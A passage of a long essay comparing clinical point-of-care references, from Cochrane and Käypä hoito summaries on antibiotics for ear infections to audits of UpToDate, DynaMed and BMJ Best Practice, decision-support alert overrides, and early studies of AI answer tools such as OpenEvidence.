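| Abnormal middle-ear test at 3 months | 241 | 227 | 14 fewer |
| Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash | 196 | 270 (227 to 319) | 74 more |

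Cochrane's reviewers find that antibiotics reduce pain at two to three days but not at 24 hours or at four to seven days. The table makes this look odd, because the estimated difference is about the same at 24 hours and larger at four to seven days. The reason is the confidence intervals. At four to seven days, the data fit anything from 124 fewer children in pain to 35 more, so the trials can't show that antibiotics helped. That is a weaker finding than "antibiotics do not reduce pain", which is how the abstract puts it. (Pain also seems to become more common after day three in the placebo groups, presumably because different trials reported at different times.)

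Some of the review's other results look more impressive. One child in seven avoids pain at 10 to 12 days, one in 11 avoids an infection in the other ear, and one in 33 avoids a burst eardrum. But the one-in-seven result comes from a single trial with 278 children, and Cochrane rates its certainty as moderate. Käypä hoito's editors mention that result in the text but leave it out of the table, which seems right.

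They also leave out information that a careful reader would want. Their table has no column for certainty, and a single "level of evidence: A" covers the whole page. Cochrane rates the certainty of individual results, from high to low. For example, it gives a low rating to its finding that immediate antibiotics reduce pain at two to three days compared with watchful waiting, because the finding depends on one trial with methodological concerns. The Finnish page indicates this uncertainty only with the word "may".

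The closing comment on the Finnish page is nearly the same as Cochrane's conclusion that watchful waiting "seems justified" for most children with mild disease. The editors dropped Cochrane's limit to high-income countries from that sentence, which does no harm in Finland. They also dropped Cochrane's advice to emphasise adequate pain relief. That omission is worse because most of these children will go home without an antibiotic.

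The editors' additions are at least as important. They open by telling the doctor that antibiotics seem most useful for children under two with both ears infected, and for children who also have a discharge from the ear. These groups don't appear in the abstract of the 2023 review. An analysis that pooled individual patients' data from six of the trials, with 1,643 children, found that doctors needed to treat four of the under-twos with both ears infected, or three of the children with a discharge, for one to benefit. The overall figure for pain at two to three days is 20. Käypä hoito doesn't state which outcome the figures of three and four refer to, so they may not be directly comparable with the 20, but a doctor deciding about one child would want to know about them.

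### Cochrane's own short format

Cochrane and its publisher, Wiley, produce a format for this purpose called the Cochrane Clinical Answer. Pettersen, in *Cochrane Clinical Answers*, traces it to clinicians' complaints about the length of full reviews. Each Clinical Answer has a clinical question, a short reply and a table of the outcomes that matter most to a practising clinician, with links to the full review. The question names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. For the ear infection review, the question would be how antibiotics affect pain and side effects in children with acute otitis media, compared with placebo or watchful waiting.

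Clinical Answers don't seem to cover every review equally. The reading list on ear infections from the Cochrane blog Evidently Cochrane (2023) includes a Clinical Answer for the review of probiotics but not for the review of antibiotics. BMJ Best Practice also uses Clinical Answers in its own topics. Its evidence page for ear infections includes one that compares delayed, immediate and no antibiotics for respiratory infections in general.

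A Clinical Answer makes a review quicker to read, but it can't supply a conclusion that the trials don't support. Pettersen's *How effective are Cochrane Clinical Answers at providing a clear response* sorted 1,200 of them in 2018 by the guidance they gave. In 18 per cent, there was at least moderate-quality evidence that the treatment worked. Another 34 per cent had weaker evidence of benefit or came with caveats, and 10 per cent pointed to net harm or to a better alternative. In the remaining 38 per cent, nobody knew whether the treatment worked. Pettersen works for Wiley and has no obvious reason to exaggerate that last figure. BMJ's Clinical Evidence rated about 3,000 treatments in a similar way and put about half of them in the unknown category. When nobody knows whether a treatment works, a doctor who wants advice needs a source whose editors are willing to go beyond the trials.

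### From the trials to a prescription

BMJ Best Practice's *Acute otitis media*, a point-of-care summary, makes a case for delayed antibiotics, where the family gets a prescription to use only if the child doesn't improve, because this may avoid unnecessary courses, side effects and cost. It warns that the approach may work less well for children under two with both ears infected, or for those with a severely bulging eardrum. It also advises doctors to give oral antibiotics only after confirming the diagnosis. Cochrane's review doesn't address that step, because the children in its trials had already been diagnosed.

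BMJ Best Practice's *NICE summary* states that the topic's recommendations come from international guidelines, supplemented by recent evidence and expert opinion. A guideline panel has therefore usually assessed the trials before BMJ's editors do, and the recommendations draw less directly on reviews than the pyramid of sources suggests.

The panel also advises on the most dangerous cases, for which the trials provide little evidence. Serious complications were so rare in the trials Cochrane reviewed that the reviewers couldn't tell whether antibiotics prevent them. If the panel waited for trial evidence, it would have no advice to give on these cases. NICE tells doctors to offer an immediate prescription to a child who is very unwell or at high risk of complications, and to send a child with mastoiditis, an infection of the bone behind the ear, to hospital.

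NICE's advice on these children dates from 2018, five years before the latest Cochrane update. The gap probably doesn't matter here, because Cochrane found its new results consistent with earlier versions of the review.

Authors of summaries differ on which children should be exceptions to the general advice against antibiotics. The older page for family doctors lists infection in both ears among the reasons to expect modest relief from antibiotics, whatever the child's age. Käypä hoito singles out children with both ears infected only if they are under two, so the two pages treat a four-year-old with both ears infected and no discharge differently. Both advise against antibiotics for most children, so a doctor who compared only their main recommendations would conclude that they agree. Publishers do have ways of handling disagreement within their own teams. UpToDate's authors and editors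 normally print one main recommendation and explain the alternatives beside it, and DynaMed's may downgrade a recommendation to conditional. Doctors would not learn from either practice that a rival product gives different advice.

### What the auditors scored

Doctors rarely compare products themselves, so they depend on others to do it. Kwag, González-Lorenzo and colleagues compared the products at the end of 2014 in *Providing Doctors With High-Quality Information* (2016), updating the 2008 audit by Banzi and colleagues. They found 26 products that claimed to be evidence-based, got access to 23, and gave each one three scores.

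The auditors scored coverage by taking 35 groups of diseases from the World Health Organization's classification and giving a product one point for each group in which it covered at least one condition. They scored editorial quality on five items: named authors, peer review, updating, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and whether the publisher took commercial money for content. They scored evidence method on another five: a systematic search for studies, preference for systematic reviews, critical appraisal, formal grading, and keeping expert opinion separate from evidence. Each of these items earned three points if adequate, one if unclear and none if missing, so the maximum for each of these two scores was 15.

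Only BMJ Best Practice, DynaMed and UpToDate were in the top quarter on all three scores. The median product scored 12 for editorial quality and 11 for evidence method, but a quarter scored 4 or less for evidence method, despite being sold as evidence-based. Seventeen of the 23 set out to make recommendations, but only seven products had a formal system for grading their strength, so at least ten gave advice without one.

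The audit is good at identifying weak products, but it can't rank the leading three, because all of them got full marks on everything. It also can't show that their advice is correct. Kwag and colleagues checked ten randomly chosen topics in each product for authors' names, disclosures and dates, which was an improvement on 2008, when the auditors relied mainly on the publishers' policies. They still used the policies to assess peer review and commercial support, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. They never compared a recommendation with the research behind it, so a product with the wrong dose of amoxicillin on a signed, dated and recently updated page would have lost no points.

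DynaMed's case shows how much the 2008 audit scores depended on the wording of policy pages. In *Review of Online Evidence-based Practice Point-of-Care Information Summary Providers*, Alper (2010), DynaMed's editor-in-chief, replied to the audit. He was surprised that DynaMed had scored less than full marks for evidence method. It seemed to have lost points on whether it preferred systematic reviews to other studies. Alper said its editors had done so for years but had never spelled this out on the policy page. They rewrote the page without changing their practice. DynaMed got full marks in the 2014 audit.

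If Alper is right, the auditors marked down a product because its web page was badly written. Auditors could just as easily overrate a product whose editors do less than its published policy describes. That error is harder to detect, because the publisher has no reason to write to the journal about it. Some of the general improvement that Kwag and colleagues found between 2008 and 2014 may also come from publishers describing themselves better. Clearer descriptions are still useful, since an outsider can't hold a publisher to a procedure it hasn't disclosed.

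### How quickly new evidence gets in

Updating is easier to test than correctness, because a researcher can note when a new study appears and then watch for it in each product. Banzi and colleagues published such a study in 2011. In 2012, Prorok and colleagues reported that timeliness varied substantially among ten online medical texts. Publishers have since changed their systems, so both studies are now historical. In 2017, Andrews and colleagues drew on earlier comparisons and thought DynaMed was probably updated most often.

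The 2014 audit has the latest independent figures among these, but its test was lenient. A product got full marks for updating if at least eight of its ten sampled topics had been revised or reviewed in the previous two years. UpToDate, DynaMed and BMJ Best Practice all passed. An editor can review a topic without adding the newest trial, so the test measures updating speed only indirectly. Hilton lists both DynaMed and BMJ Best Practice as updated "daily", but this describes the whole product, and a given topic may go unchanged for months.

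BMJ Best Practice's *Evidence Matters*, an earlier account of the process, said the editors aimed to include urgent drug safety changes within 24 to 48 hours, practice-changing evidence within one month, and evidence confirming current practice within three months. The current page keeps the same order of priority but no longer gives times. The editors may be as fast as before, but subscribers can no longer tell whether an update is late.

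In the ear infection example, Cochrane published its update in November 2023, and Käypä hoito's page is dated 17 April 2024, about five months later. By then the review's search was 14 months old. A summary whose editors wait for a systematic review therefore lags behind the research even if they update it promptly, which is one reason all three publishers also watch for individual trials.

### Who pays the experts

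Drug companies often seek advice from the same leading specialists that publishers of point-of-care summaries want as authors. All three products handle the resulting conflicts of interest through disclosure. Wolters Kluwer evaluates every contributor's interests and prints the disclosures on each topic. Hilton reports that DynaMed also states its editors' conflicts, and BMJ Best Practice requires contributors to declare theirs. The policy of its parent company, BMJ Group, also covers staff, board members, freelancers and peer reviewers, and the company may end a contract affected by a conflict (BMJ Group, 2025).

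Disclosure is the weakest of the available safeguards, because it works only if readers read the declaration and know how far to discount the advice. The physicians in Cook's groups mostly stopped questioning a reference once they had adopted it. The BMJ, the group's medical journal, went further in 2014. It bars people with relevant financial ties to industry from writing editorials, clinical reviews and most practice articles (BMJ, 2016). The ban doesn't list point-of-care topics, although a doctor is more likely to prescribe from a BMJ Best Practice topic than from an editorial.

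The evidence about the publishers' own income is more reassuring. The 2014 audit gave full marks for editorial quality only to products whose publishers took no commercial support for content, and UpToDate, DynaMed and BMJ Best Practice all got full marks. Andrews and colleagues thought that DynaMed carried the least risk of conflicts of interest among the products they compared. This may be because its salaried staff do much of the appraisal and writing that UpToDate gives to outside specialists. DynaMed's policy also defines a strong recommendation partly by the confidence of clinicians who have no conflicts of interest. That rule covers the recommendations where a company's money could do most damage, but it protects patients only if the editors know about every conflict.

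## Do these tools improve decisions, and does it matter how the advice arrives?

Point-of-care summaries help clinicians find correct answers and seem to change some of their decisions, but researchers haven't shown convincingly that patients are healthier as a result. The evidence is weaker for decisions than for answers, and weakest for patients' health, because the studies get harder to run. Researchers can test how quickly doctors find an answer with a few dozen volunteers, but to test whether a subscription saves lives, they would have to randomly assign hospitals to receive it or not and follow many thousands of patients.

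### Finding the answer

The 2014 audit didn't show whether UpToDate or DynaMed was better. In *UpToDate versus DynaMed* (2021), Bradley-Ridout, Nekolaichuk and colleagues compared the two in use. They gave 57 residents at the University of Toronto a five-minute lesson on each product, then asked each resident to answer four multiple-choice questions, two with each product's mobile app. They drew the questions at random from a small set based on self-assessment books for doctors, having checked that both products contained the answers.

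The residents were equally accurate with both products, answering an average of 1.35 of the two questions correctly with UpToDate and 1.36 with DynaMed. They got about a third of the questions wrong, even though the right answers were available. They were faster with UpToDate, taking 304 seconds for the two questions compared with 459 with DynaMed.

Familiarity could explain the difference in speed. All but one of the residents had definitely used UpToDate before, for nearly four years on average, while only 11 had used DynaMed. Bradley-Ridout and colleagues doubt that a five-minute lesson made up for this, and suggest repeating the study with new medical students. The residents were also more confident in the answers they found in UpToDate (6.8 out of 10, against 5.8), but those answers were no more likely to be right.

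*Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource* (Cook, Enders and colleagues, 2014) found a much larger difference between sources. The study tested AskMayoExpert, the Mayo Clinic's own concise reference, with 59 clinicians in 2009. Each clinician answered one question with AskMayoExpert and another with any other online source of their choice. One question asked whether a man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had any feature that called for warfarin instead of aspirin to prevent a stroke (he didn't). The other asked when to repeat a heart scan in a patient with apical ballooning syndrome, an uncommon heart condition (after four to six weeks).

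| Result | AskMayoExpert | Other online sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, atrial fibrillation | 27 of 30 (90%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| Correct, apical ballooning | 24 of 29 (83%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Median time, atrial fibrillation | 2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Median time, apical ballooning | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Wrong answers among those given with confidence | 6 of 50 (12%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |

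The main outcome combined accuracy, confidence and speed. When clinicians used AskMayoExpert rather than other sources, they were 2.5 times as likely at any given moment to have reached a correct answer that they were at least 80 per cent sure of (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.8). Roughly three-quarters reached such an answer with AskMayoExpert, compared with under a third with other sources.

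The last row of the table, which adds up the results for both questions, may matter more for patients, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong answer will probably act on it, while one who knows she hasn't found the answer can ask a colleague. More than four in ten of the confident answers from other sources were wrong.

The trial was probably biased towards AskMayoExpert. Cook and colleagues had developed it, and one of them wrote the first version of the questions. They acknowledge that the questions may have favoured material unique to their product. Of the 1,474 people they invited, all of whom had used AskMayoExpert at least once, only 59 took part. Every participant also used AskMayoExpert first, so anyone who was tired or in a hurry by the second question was using a different resource.

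The trial also didn't test what happens when the reference lacks an answer. AskMayoExpert had answers on 490 topics at the time, evidently including both test questions, so the figure of 2.5 is an estimate of how much a short reference helps when it contains the answer.

Other comparisons mostly favour summaries over searching the research directly. *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources* (Maggio, Aakre and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 25 comparative studies published between 2003 and 2016. In one, 70 doctors found answers to more of their questions with UpToDate than with PubMed, and did so much faster. In another, by the founder of DynaMed, clinicians found answers more often with DynaMed than with sources of their own choice, but no faster. Knowledge test scores did not differ significantly among 18 medical students who used Wikipedia, UpToDate or a collection of medical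 textbooks, though so small a study could easily have missed a difference.

### From an answer to a decision

A correct answer helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it. Izcovich, Criniti and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of a GRADE-based medical question answering system on physician behaviour*, tested whether doctors do at a hospital in Buenos Aires. They used questions from morning report, a meeting where the doctors on a service discuss their cases. Over about a year, a physician trained in evidence-based medicine noted 553 questions at 131 of these meetings. Most didn't qualify, for example because the decision had already been made, and there was no time to answer another 31, which left 124 questions.

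The physician searched for up to two hours on each question, starting with guidelines and systematic reviews, and then wrote a short summary of the case and the evidence. The summary stated how certain the evidence was and made a recommendation using GRADE. The researchers randomised each question only after the physician had written its summary. An administrator gave 62 of the summaries to the treating doctors within two to four hours of the question and filed the other 62. Two assessors who didn't know which summaries the doctors had received then checked what the doctors had done.

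The doctors' decisions matched the recommendation for 49 of the 62 questions whose summaries they received (79 per cent) and for 27 of the 62 whose summaries they did not receive (44 per cent). About one decision therefore changed for every three summaries they received.

The trial was small but carefully designed. The same 14 doctors handled both sets of questions, so differences in their skill can't explain the result. They didn't learn the trial's purpose until it was over. A summary in their email wouldn't have seemed odd, because the hospital had answered questions this way since 2009. But their training in evidence-based medicine may have made them more inclined than most doctors to use the summaries.

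The result can't be credited to UpToDate or products like it, because the physician left out any question that somebody at the meeting could answer immediately, often by looking in UpToDate. A specialist also wrote each summary for one patient, with up to two hours to do it, and few hospitals could afford that for every question.

A decision that agrees with a recommendation isn't necessarily a good one. The certainty of the evidence was low or very low for 88 of the 124 questions. The summaries also had nearly the same effect for strong and weak recommendations, making agreement 1.9 times as likely for strong ones and 1.7 times as likely for weak ones. Izcovich and colleagues take this to mean that doctors found both kinds useful. More worryingly, it could also mean that the doctors paid little attention to the difference.

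Some quickly written recommendations will also be wrong. Izcovich and co-workers later checked 200 recommendations produced by two rapid methods and classified 13 (6.5 per cent) as potentially misleading. They thought proper use of a database of reviews, or a summary of findings table, could have prevented six of the 13.

Patients did about equally well in both groups. Four of the 60 patients whose doctors received a summary died in hospital, compared with five of the other 60. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

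### Do patients do better?

Maggio and colleagues pooled the studies that compared having an electronic reference with not having one. They report that what clinicians did, such as ordering the right test, improved by an average of 0.47 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.67). Patient outcomes, such as complications and length of stay, improved by 0.19 (0.07 to 0.32). Each figure is a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. This lets researchers combine studies that measured different things. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

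The sizes are easier to picture as numbers of patients. Suppose 50 in 100 patients get the right treatment when their doctors have no reference. An effect of 0.47 would raise that to about 70. Suppose 10 in 100 patients have a complication. An effect of 0.19 would lower that to about 7. (The starting figures are invented, and the results come from a standard conversion between standardised differences and odds ratios.)

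A hospital that buys UpToDate shouldn't expect these improvements. The effects on clinicians' behaviour ranged from 0.01 (practically nothing) to 1.67 (very large), and chance explains very little of that variation. Hospitals or researchers had also built many of the tools locally for one purpose, such as managing angina or treating asthma in an emergency. A tool that covers one disease can give much more specific instructions than a general reference like UpToDate, which covers thousands of topics.

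Only five of the 25 studies were randomised trials, and two of those compared using a reference with not using one and measured what happened to real patients. One tested the angina software and the other tested a program for assessing genetic risk. None of the five tested UpToDate, DynaMed or BMJ Best Practice. The average score for study quality was 2.3 out of 6.

"Patient effects" is a generous label too, since it includes whether patients received the best management, which is really another measure of what clinicians did. (The abstract and the main text also disagree about which of the two averages comes from seven studies and which from eight.)

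Commercial bias is a less convincing objection to the averages. Ten of the 25 studies had a potential conflict of interest, such as funding from a publisher. When Maggio and colleagues excluded these studies, the estimates rose to 0.94 for behaviour and 0.31 for patients, but they were very imprecise and based on only three and four studies respectively.

The largest studies in the review compared hospitals that had access to UpToDate with hospitals that didn't. Bonis and colleagues (2008) studied 5,515 hospitals and found no significant difference in mortality. Isaac and colleagues (2012) studied 3,322 and found mortality 0.1 percentage points lower where doctors had access, or one fewer death per 1,000 patients. UpToDate funded both studies.

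Preventing one death in 1,000 would be an impressive benefit from a reference website, but these studies can't show that UpToDate was the cause. Hospitals that buy it may also have more money, more specialists, better computer systems, or managers who take a closer interest in quality, any of which could lower mortality. Researchers can adjust for differences they have data on, such as how ill the patients were, but they have no good measure of how well a hospital is run. The studies also compared hospitals by whether they had access to UpToDate, not by whether doctors used it, so they can't show whether doctors opened it for the patients who survived.

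UpToDate's funding is another reason for caution, although a study that found no significant difference in mortality was still published. The design of both studies is a more serious problem, regardless of who paid for them. A health system about to buy a reference could run a better test by first giving it to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and comparing the two halves before extending it to the rest. Moorhead and colleagues have already shown that researchers can randomise doctors' access to journals.

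### Advice the doctor didn't ask for

UpToDate can't help a doctor who never opens it, and clinicians pursue only about half of their questions. Clinical decision support is supposed to deal with this by bringing the advice to the doctor. An alert appears when she does something that might cause harm, such as prescribing a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. A reminder prompts her to do something she may have forgotten, such as vaccinating a patient. An infobutton opens a reference only if she clicks on it.

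Researchers call advice "push" if it appears without a click and "pull" if the doctor has to open it. Some push advice is also interruptive, which means the doctor can't continue until she responds to it.

The best overall estimate of what decision support achieves comes from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), or one extra patient in 17. In the typical control group, 39 per cent of patients received that care, so with decision support about 45 per cent would, and more than half still would not.

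The effect on health was smaller still. Thirty of the trials reported outcomes such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or had a bleed, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar called these systems' current performance disappointing and argued for a change of direction.

The gain of 5.8 points is equivalent to roughly 0.2 on the scale that Maggio and colleagues used, less than half the 0.47 they found for references. This doesn't establish that references work better than alerts, because the figure for references might be inflated. Most of the studies of references were not randomised, while nearly nine in ten of the decision support trials were, and weaker designs often exaggerate benefits.

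Results also varied widely around the average. A quarter of the decision support trials reported improvements of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that successful systems shared. Systems that made doctors give a reason for rejecting the advice did better by 4.8 points, and those that let doctors carry out the advice from the same screen did better by 4.4. Systems for treating children did better by 14.7 points, but only nine trials were in paediatrics. A statistical model combining the strongest predictors left most of the variation unexplained.

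More recent reviews differ in tone but are consistent with these results. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers only warnings that two drugs may be harmful together. It found just eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't significantly reduce harmful interactions or deaths.

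*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) is more positive. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies reviewed, and seven of the ten studies that reported on patients also found a benefit. But counting successful studies is a poor way to judge how well alerts work, because a gain of one percentage point counts as much as a gain of 60. Small improvements from nearly every system would produce both Bell's high count and Kwan's low average.

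### Why doctors override alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the alerts they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. For drug interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated an average of 79.8 per cent. This preprint hadn't been peer reviewed when it was posted, but its figure is well within the range from the 2020 review.

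The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. A doctor may see the same alert for many patients, or get alerts from several systems at once. She may then dismiss an important warning along with the trivial ones. Few designers seem to have taken this seriously. Only 19 of the 129 trials Kwan and colleagues included mentioned alert fatigue in the design of the system.

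A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, however, because clinicians are right to override many alerts. Two kinds of alert from an outpatient study in Poly and colleagues' review show how misleading the rate can be. The last two columns are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Out of 100 alerts | Overridden | Rightly overridden | Wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
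| Drug interaction | 60 | 7 | 53 |

The doctors overrode more of the allergy alerts, but reviewers agreed with nearly all of those overrides. Many entries in allergy records are out of date or list a drug that the patient has since taken safely. The doctors overrode fewer of the interaction alerts but made far more mistakes with them. A hospital that used the override rate to decide which alerts needed attention would start with the allergy alerts, when the interaction alerts are the bigger problem.

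Judging which overrides are right is also difficult. In a second study with the same lead author, at a teaching hospital, reviewers approved 62 per cent of the overrides of interaction alerts, compared with 12 per cent in the first. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the figure for interaction alerts ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. The doctors and patients differed between studies, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range, so the reviewers were probably using different standards.

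The reason doctors most often give for overriding an alert is "will monitor". This may be an excuse, but it can also be sensible. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, a hospital study, followed up warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors changed the medication of only 3 of 154 patients, but they often ordered a heart tracing (ECG), and these tracings revealed the three dangerous cases. The researchers still think the doctors missed opportunities, because many of the drugs had safer alternatives.

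Doctors also seem to be more careful when more is at stake. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, doctors overrode 57 per cent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least ill. If doctors had stopped reading the alerts, the rates would probably be about the same for every patient. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents.

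Repeating alerts probably makes them less effective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of warnings about common painkillers based on patients' genes, found that each additional alert made an override more likely. This could be fatigue, but the software also sent alerts for repeat prescriptions, and a doctor whose patient had already taken the drug without trouble had good reason to ignore the second warning. The paper suggests letting doctors silence an alert for a year, which would help in either case.

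Another solution is to make alerts harder to dismiss. This can change what doctors do, but it relies on the software being right. Bell and colleagues describe an alert that doctors could hardly override, and it delayed treatment for four patients.

Override rates also count only advice that appears on screen. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, asked how often clinicians use decision support of any kind. Average use was 34 per cent, according to results quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. Only about one in eight otherwise suitable studies reported a usage figure. So when a trial of decision support finds no benefit, readers often can't tell whether the advice was poor or hardly anyone used it.

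### Is it better to let doctors choose?

Very few studies have directly compared advice that appears automatically (push) with advice that clinicians choose to open (pull). Maggio and colleagues conclude that clinicians benefit from choosing when to open a resource, but this rests on one 2016 study of a hospital's own antibiotic guide, covering 18,360 patients. Clinicians followed the guide's suggestions more often when they had chosen to open it than when it appeared automatically. The standardised difference was very large, at 1.28.

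The number of patients makes this result look stronger than it is, and the study scored only 2 out of 6 for quality. Doctors who open an antibiotic guide are usually unsure what to prescribe, so they are already inclined to follow it, while doctors who see the same guide unasked may have made up their minds. The two groups would probably have behaved differently even if the way the advice arrived made no difference.

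Only one other study in the review compared two ways of using the same product. In it, 26 residents used two parts of a reference called InfoRetriever, one that gave advice based on patient details they typed in and one that contained general information. Residents reported changing their care slightly more often after using the first part, a difference of 0.11. The study didn't test choice, relied on residents' judgments of their own behaviour, and scored 0 out of 6.

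The results from Kwan and colleagues point slightly the other way. Push systems did 2.4 percentage points better than pull systems, but the confidence interval runs from 3.5 points worse to 8.2 points better, and only 13 of the trials tested pull systems. Interruptive systems did 3.2 points better than others, which could also be chance. The comparisons are between trials that differed in many other ways, so they can't settle the question either.

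Whether advice addresses the doctor's immediate concern may matter more than who starts the exchange. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up listing the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic, which appears while a doctor is trying to stop a very sick patient from getting worse. She will probably ignore it because she isn't thinking about the public health consequences of overusing antibiotics at that moment. In Buenos Aires, doctors also received advice without looking for it, by email and on paper, but each summary answered a question about their own patient from that morning's meeting. The summaries changed about one decision in three. The trials are too different for a fair comparison with Kwan's one patient in 17, but a difference that large is at least consistent with this explanation.

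Lookup tools only help a doctor who knows she has a question, and better design can't remove that limitation. If she has never heard that two drugs interact, she has no reason to open UpToDate or click an infobutton before prescribing them. An alert can reach her in time, unless she has seen so many irrelevant ones that day that she dismisses it unread.

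## What changes when an AI system writes the answer on demand?

An AI answer tool uses a language model to write an answer, with citations, to a clinician's question. Like UpToDate, it helps only a doctor who knows she has a question, but she doesn't have to find the right topic and then the right paragraph. The best known is OpenEvidence, which Daniel Nadler founded in 2022. American clinicians, including many of the Buffalo residents, use it for free. UpToDate now has a competing product called Expert AI.

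### From question to cited answer

Suppose a doctor asks whether to prescribe antibiotics for a four-year-old with two infected ears, no discharge and mild pain. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with her question. The model writes an answer based on those passages, and the software adds links to the documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Without the search, the model would rely on what it learned in training, and it might cite papers that don't exist.

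Eric Oermann, who directs a health AI laboratory at NYU Langone, warns in Palmer (2026), *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that these systems can pick the wrong references. The model can also misread the right reference, or leave out the one warning that mattered for this child. According to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, OpenEvidence rejects answers that aren't properly sourced, but a citation doesn't show that the model interpreted the source correctly. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, lists interpretive errors, even with accurate citations, as one of the tool's limitations.

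A BMJ Best Practice topic exists before the doctor has her question. It has a named author, outside experts reviewed it when it was new, and every reader sees the same text until an editor changes it. An AI tool writes a new answer each time, and normally nobody reads that answer before the doctor does. (Doximity, a rival of OpenEvidence, has specialists review a subset of its generated answers.)

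Käypä hoito's page and the older page for family doctors give different advice about the four-year-old, and a doctor who opened both would notice. An AI tool might find only one of them, or merge the two into a single recommendation that hides the disagreement.

OpenEvidence and Expert AI also search different collections. OpenEvidence has licensed content from leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the 13 journals of the JAMA Network, and datadrivenmed puts the collection at 35 million publications. Expert AI, launched in September 2025, draws on UpToDate's topics, according to Vera Health's *Is ChatGPT safe for doctors?*, a blog post by a competitor. So a specialist has written the text behind an Expert AI answer and an editor has reviewed it, but neither has seen the answer itself. OpenEvidence can use a trial that UpToDate hasn't covered yet, but no editor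 will have weighed that trial against older ones.

This may also explain why Wolters Kluwer bars UpToDate's authors from writing topics with generative AI while it sells a tool that generates answers from those topics. If a model wrote the topics too, there would be no human-written text to check the answers against.

Speed depends on how much searching the software does. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives OpenEvidence's own figures for three versions. The default takes under five seconds, one that searches more thoroughly and is more likely to ask for clarification takes around 30 seconds, and one that writes a full report on a complex case takes five minutes. The residents in Toronto needed about two and a half minutes per question with UpToDate, but that included reading time, which OpenEvidence's figures leave out.

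### Who uses it, and for what

The best figures on use come from a study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital and published in JAMA in October 2026. They examined 271 million queries that 952,008 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average number of queries per active user rose from 18 a month to 39.5. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, about 90 per cent of users in 2026 came back the following month, up from about 70 per cent in early 2024.

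OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors, although it didn't fund the study. JAMA's publisher also sells content to OpenEvidence, under the agreement described in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. These connections would be a bigger problem in a study of whether the answers were right. For a count of queries, the main risk is an error in the company's logs, which the Harvard researchers had to rely on.

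The company's own claims about its reach are harder to use because in 2026 it has claimed both about 40 per cent of American physicians and about two-thirds of them, presumably using different definitions of a user. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives 42 million questions for October 2026. The JAMA figures imply about 28 million for June. If both figures cover the same users, use grew by about half in four months.

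Even so, physicians probably take only a minority of their questions to OpenEvidence. They averaged 37.1 queries a month, and some of those will be follow-ups to earlier queries. A physician who sees 300 patients a month (an invented figure) would have about 170 questions at the rate Del Fiol and colleagues found.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that researchers used a language model to sort the queries by purpose, and that 51.9 per cent concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1 per cent of physicians' queries, and diagnosis only 13.9 per cent. The difference matters when reading research on medical AI, much of which tests diagnosis or exam questions.

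Physicians also often asked about topics outside their own specialty. The share of such queries ranged from 35 per cent among cancer and blood specialists to 88 per cent among emergency doctors, according to Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). The figure for emergency doctors may be high only because their patients can have any disease. But about 70 per cent of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is less able to spot a mistake.

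### Two tests with opposite results

Whether these tools answer better than an ordinary chatbot is disputed. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and Expert AI with three general-purpose models on 1,000 questions. Half came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and half from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. The general-purpose models scored higher.

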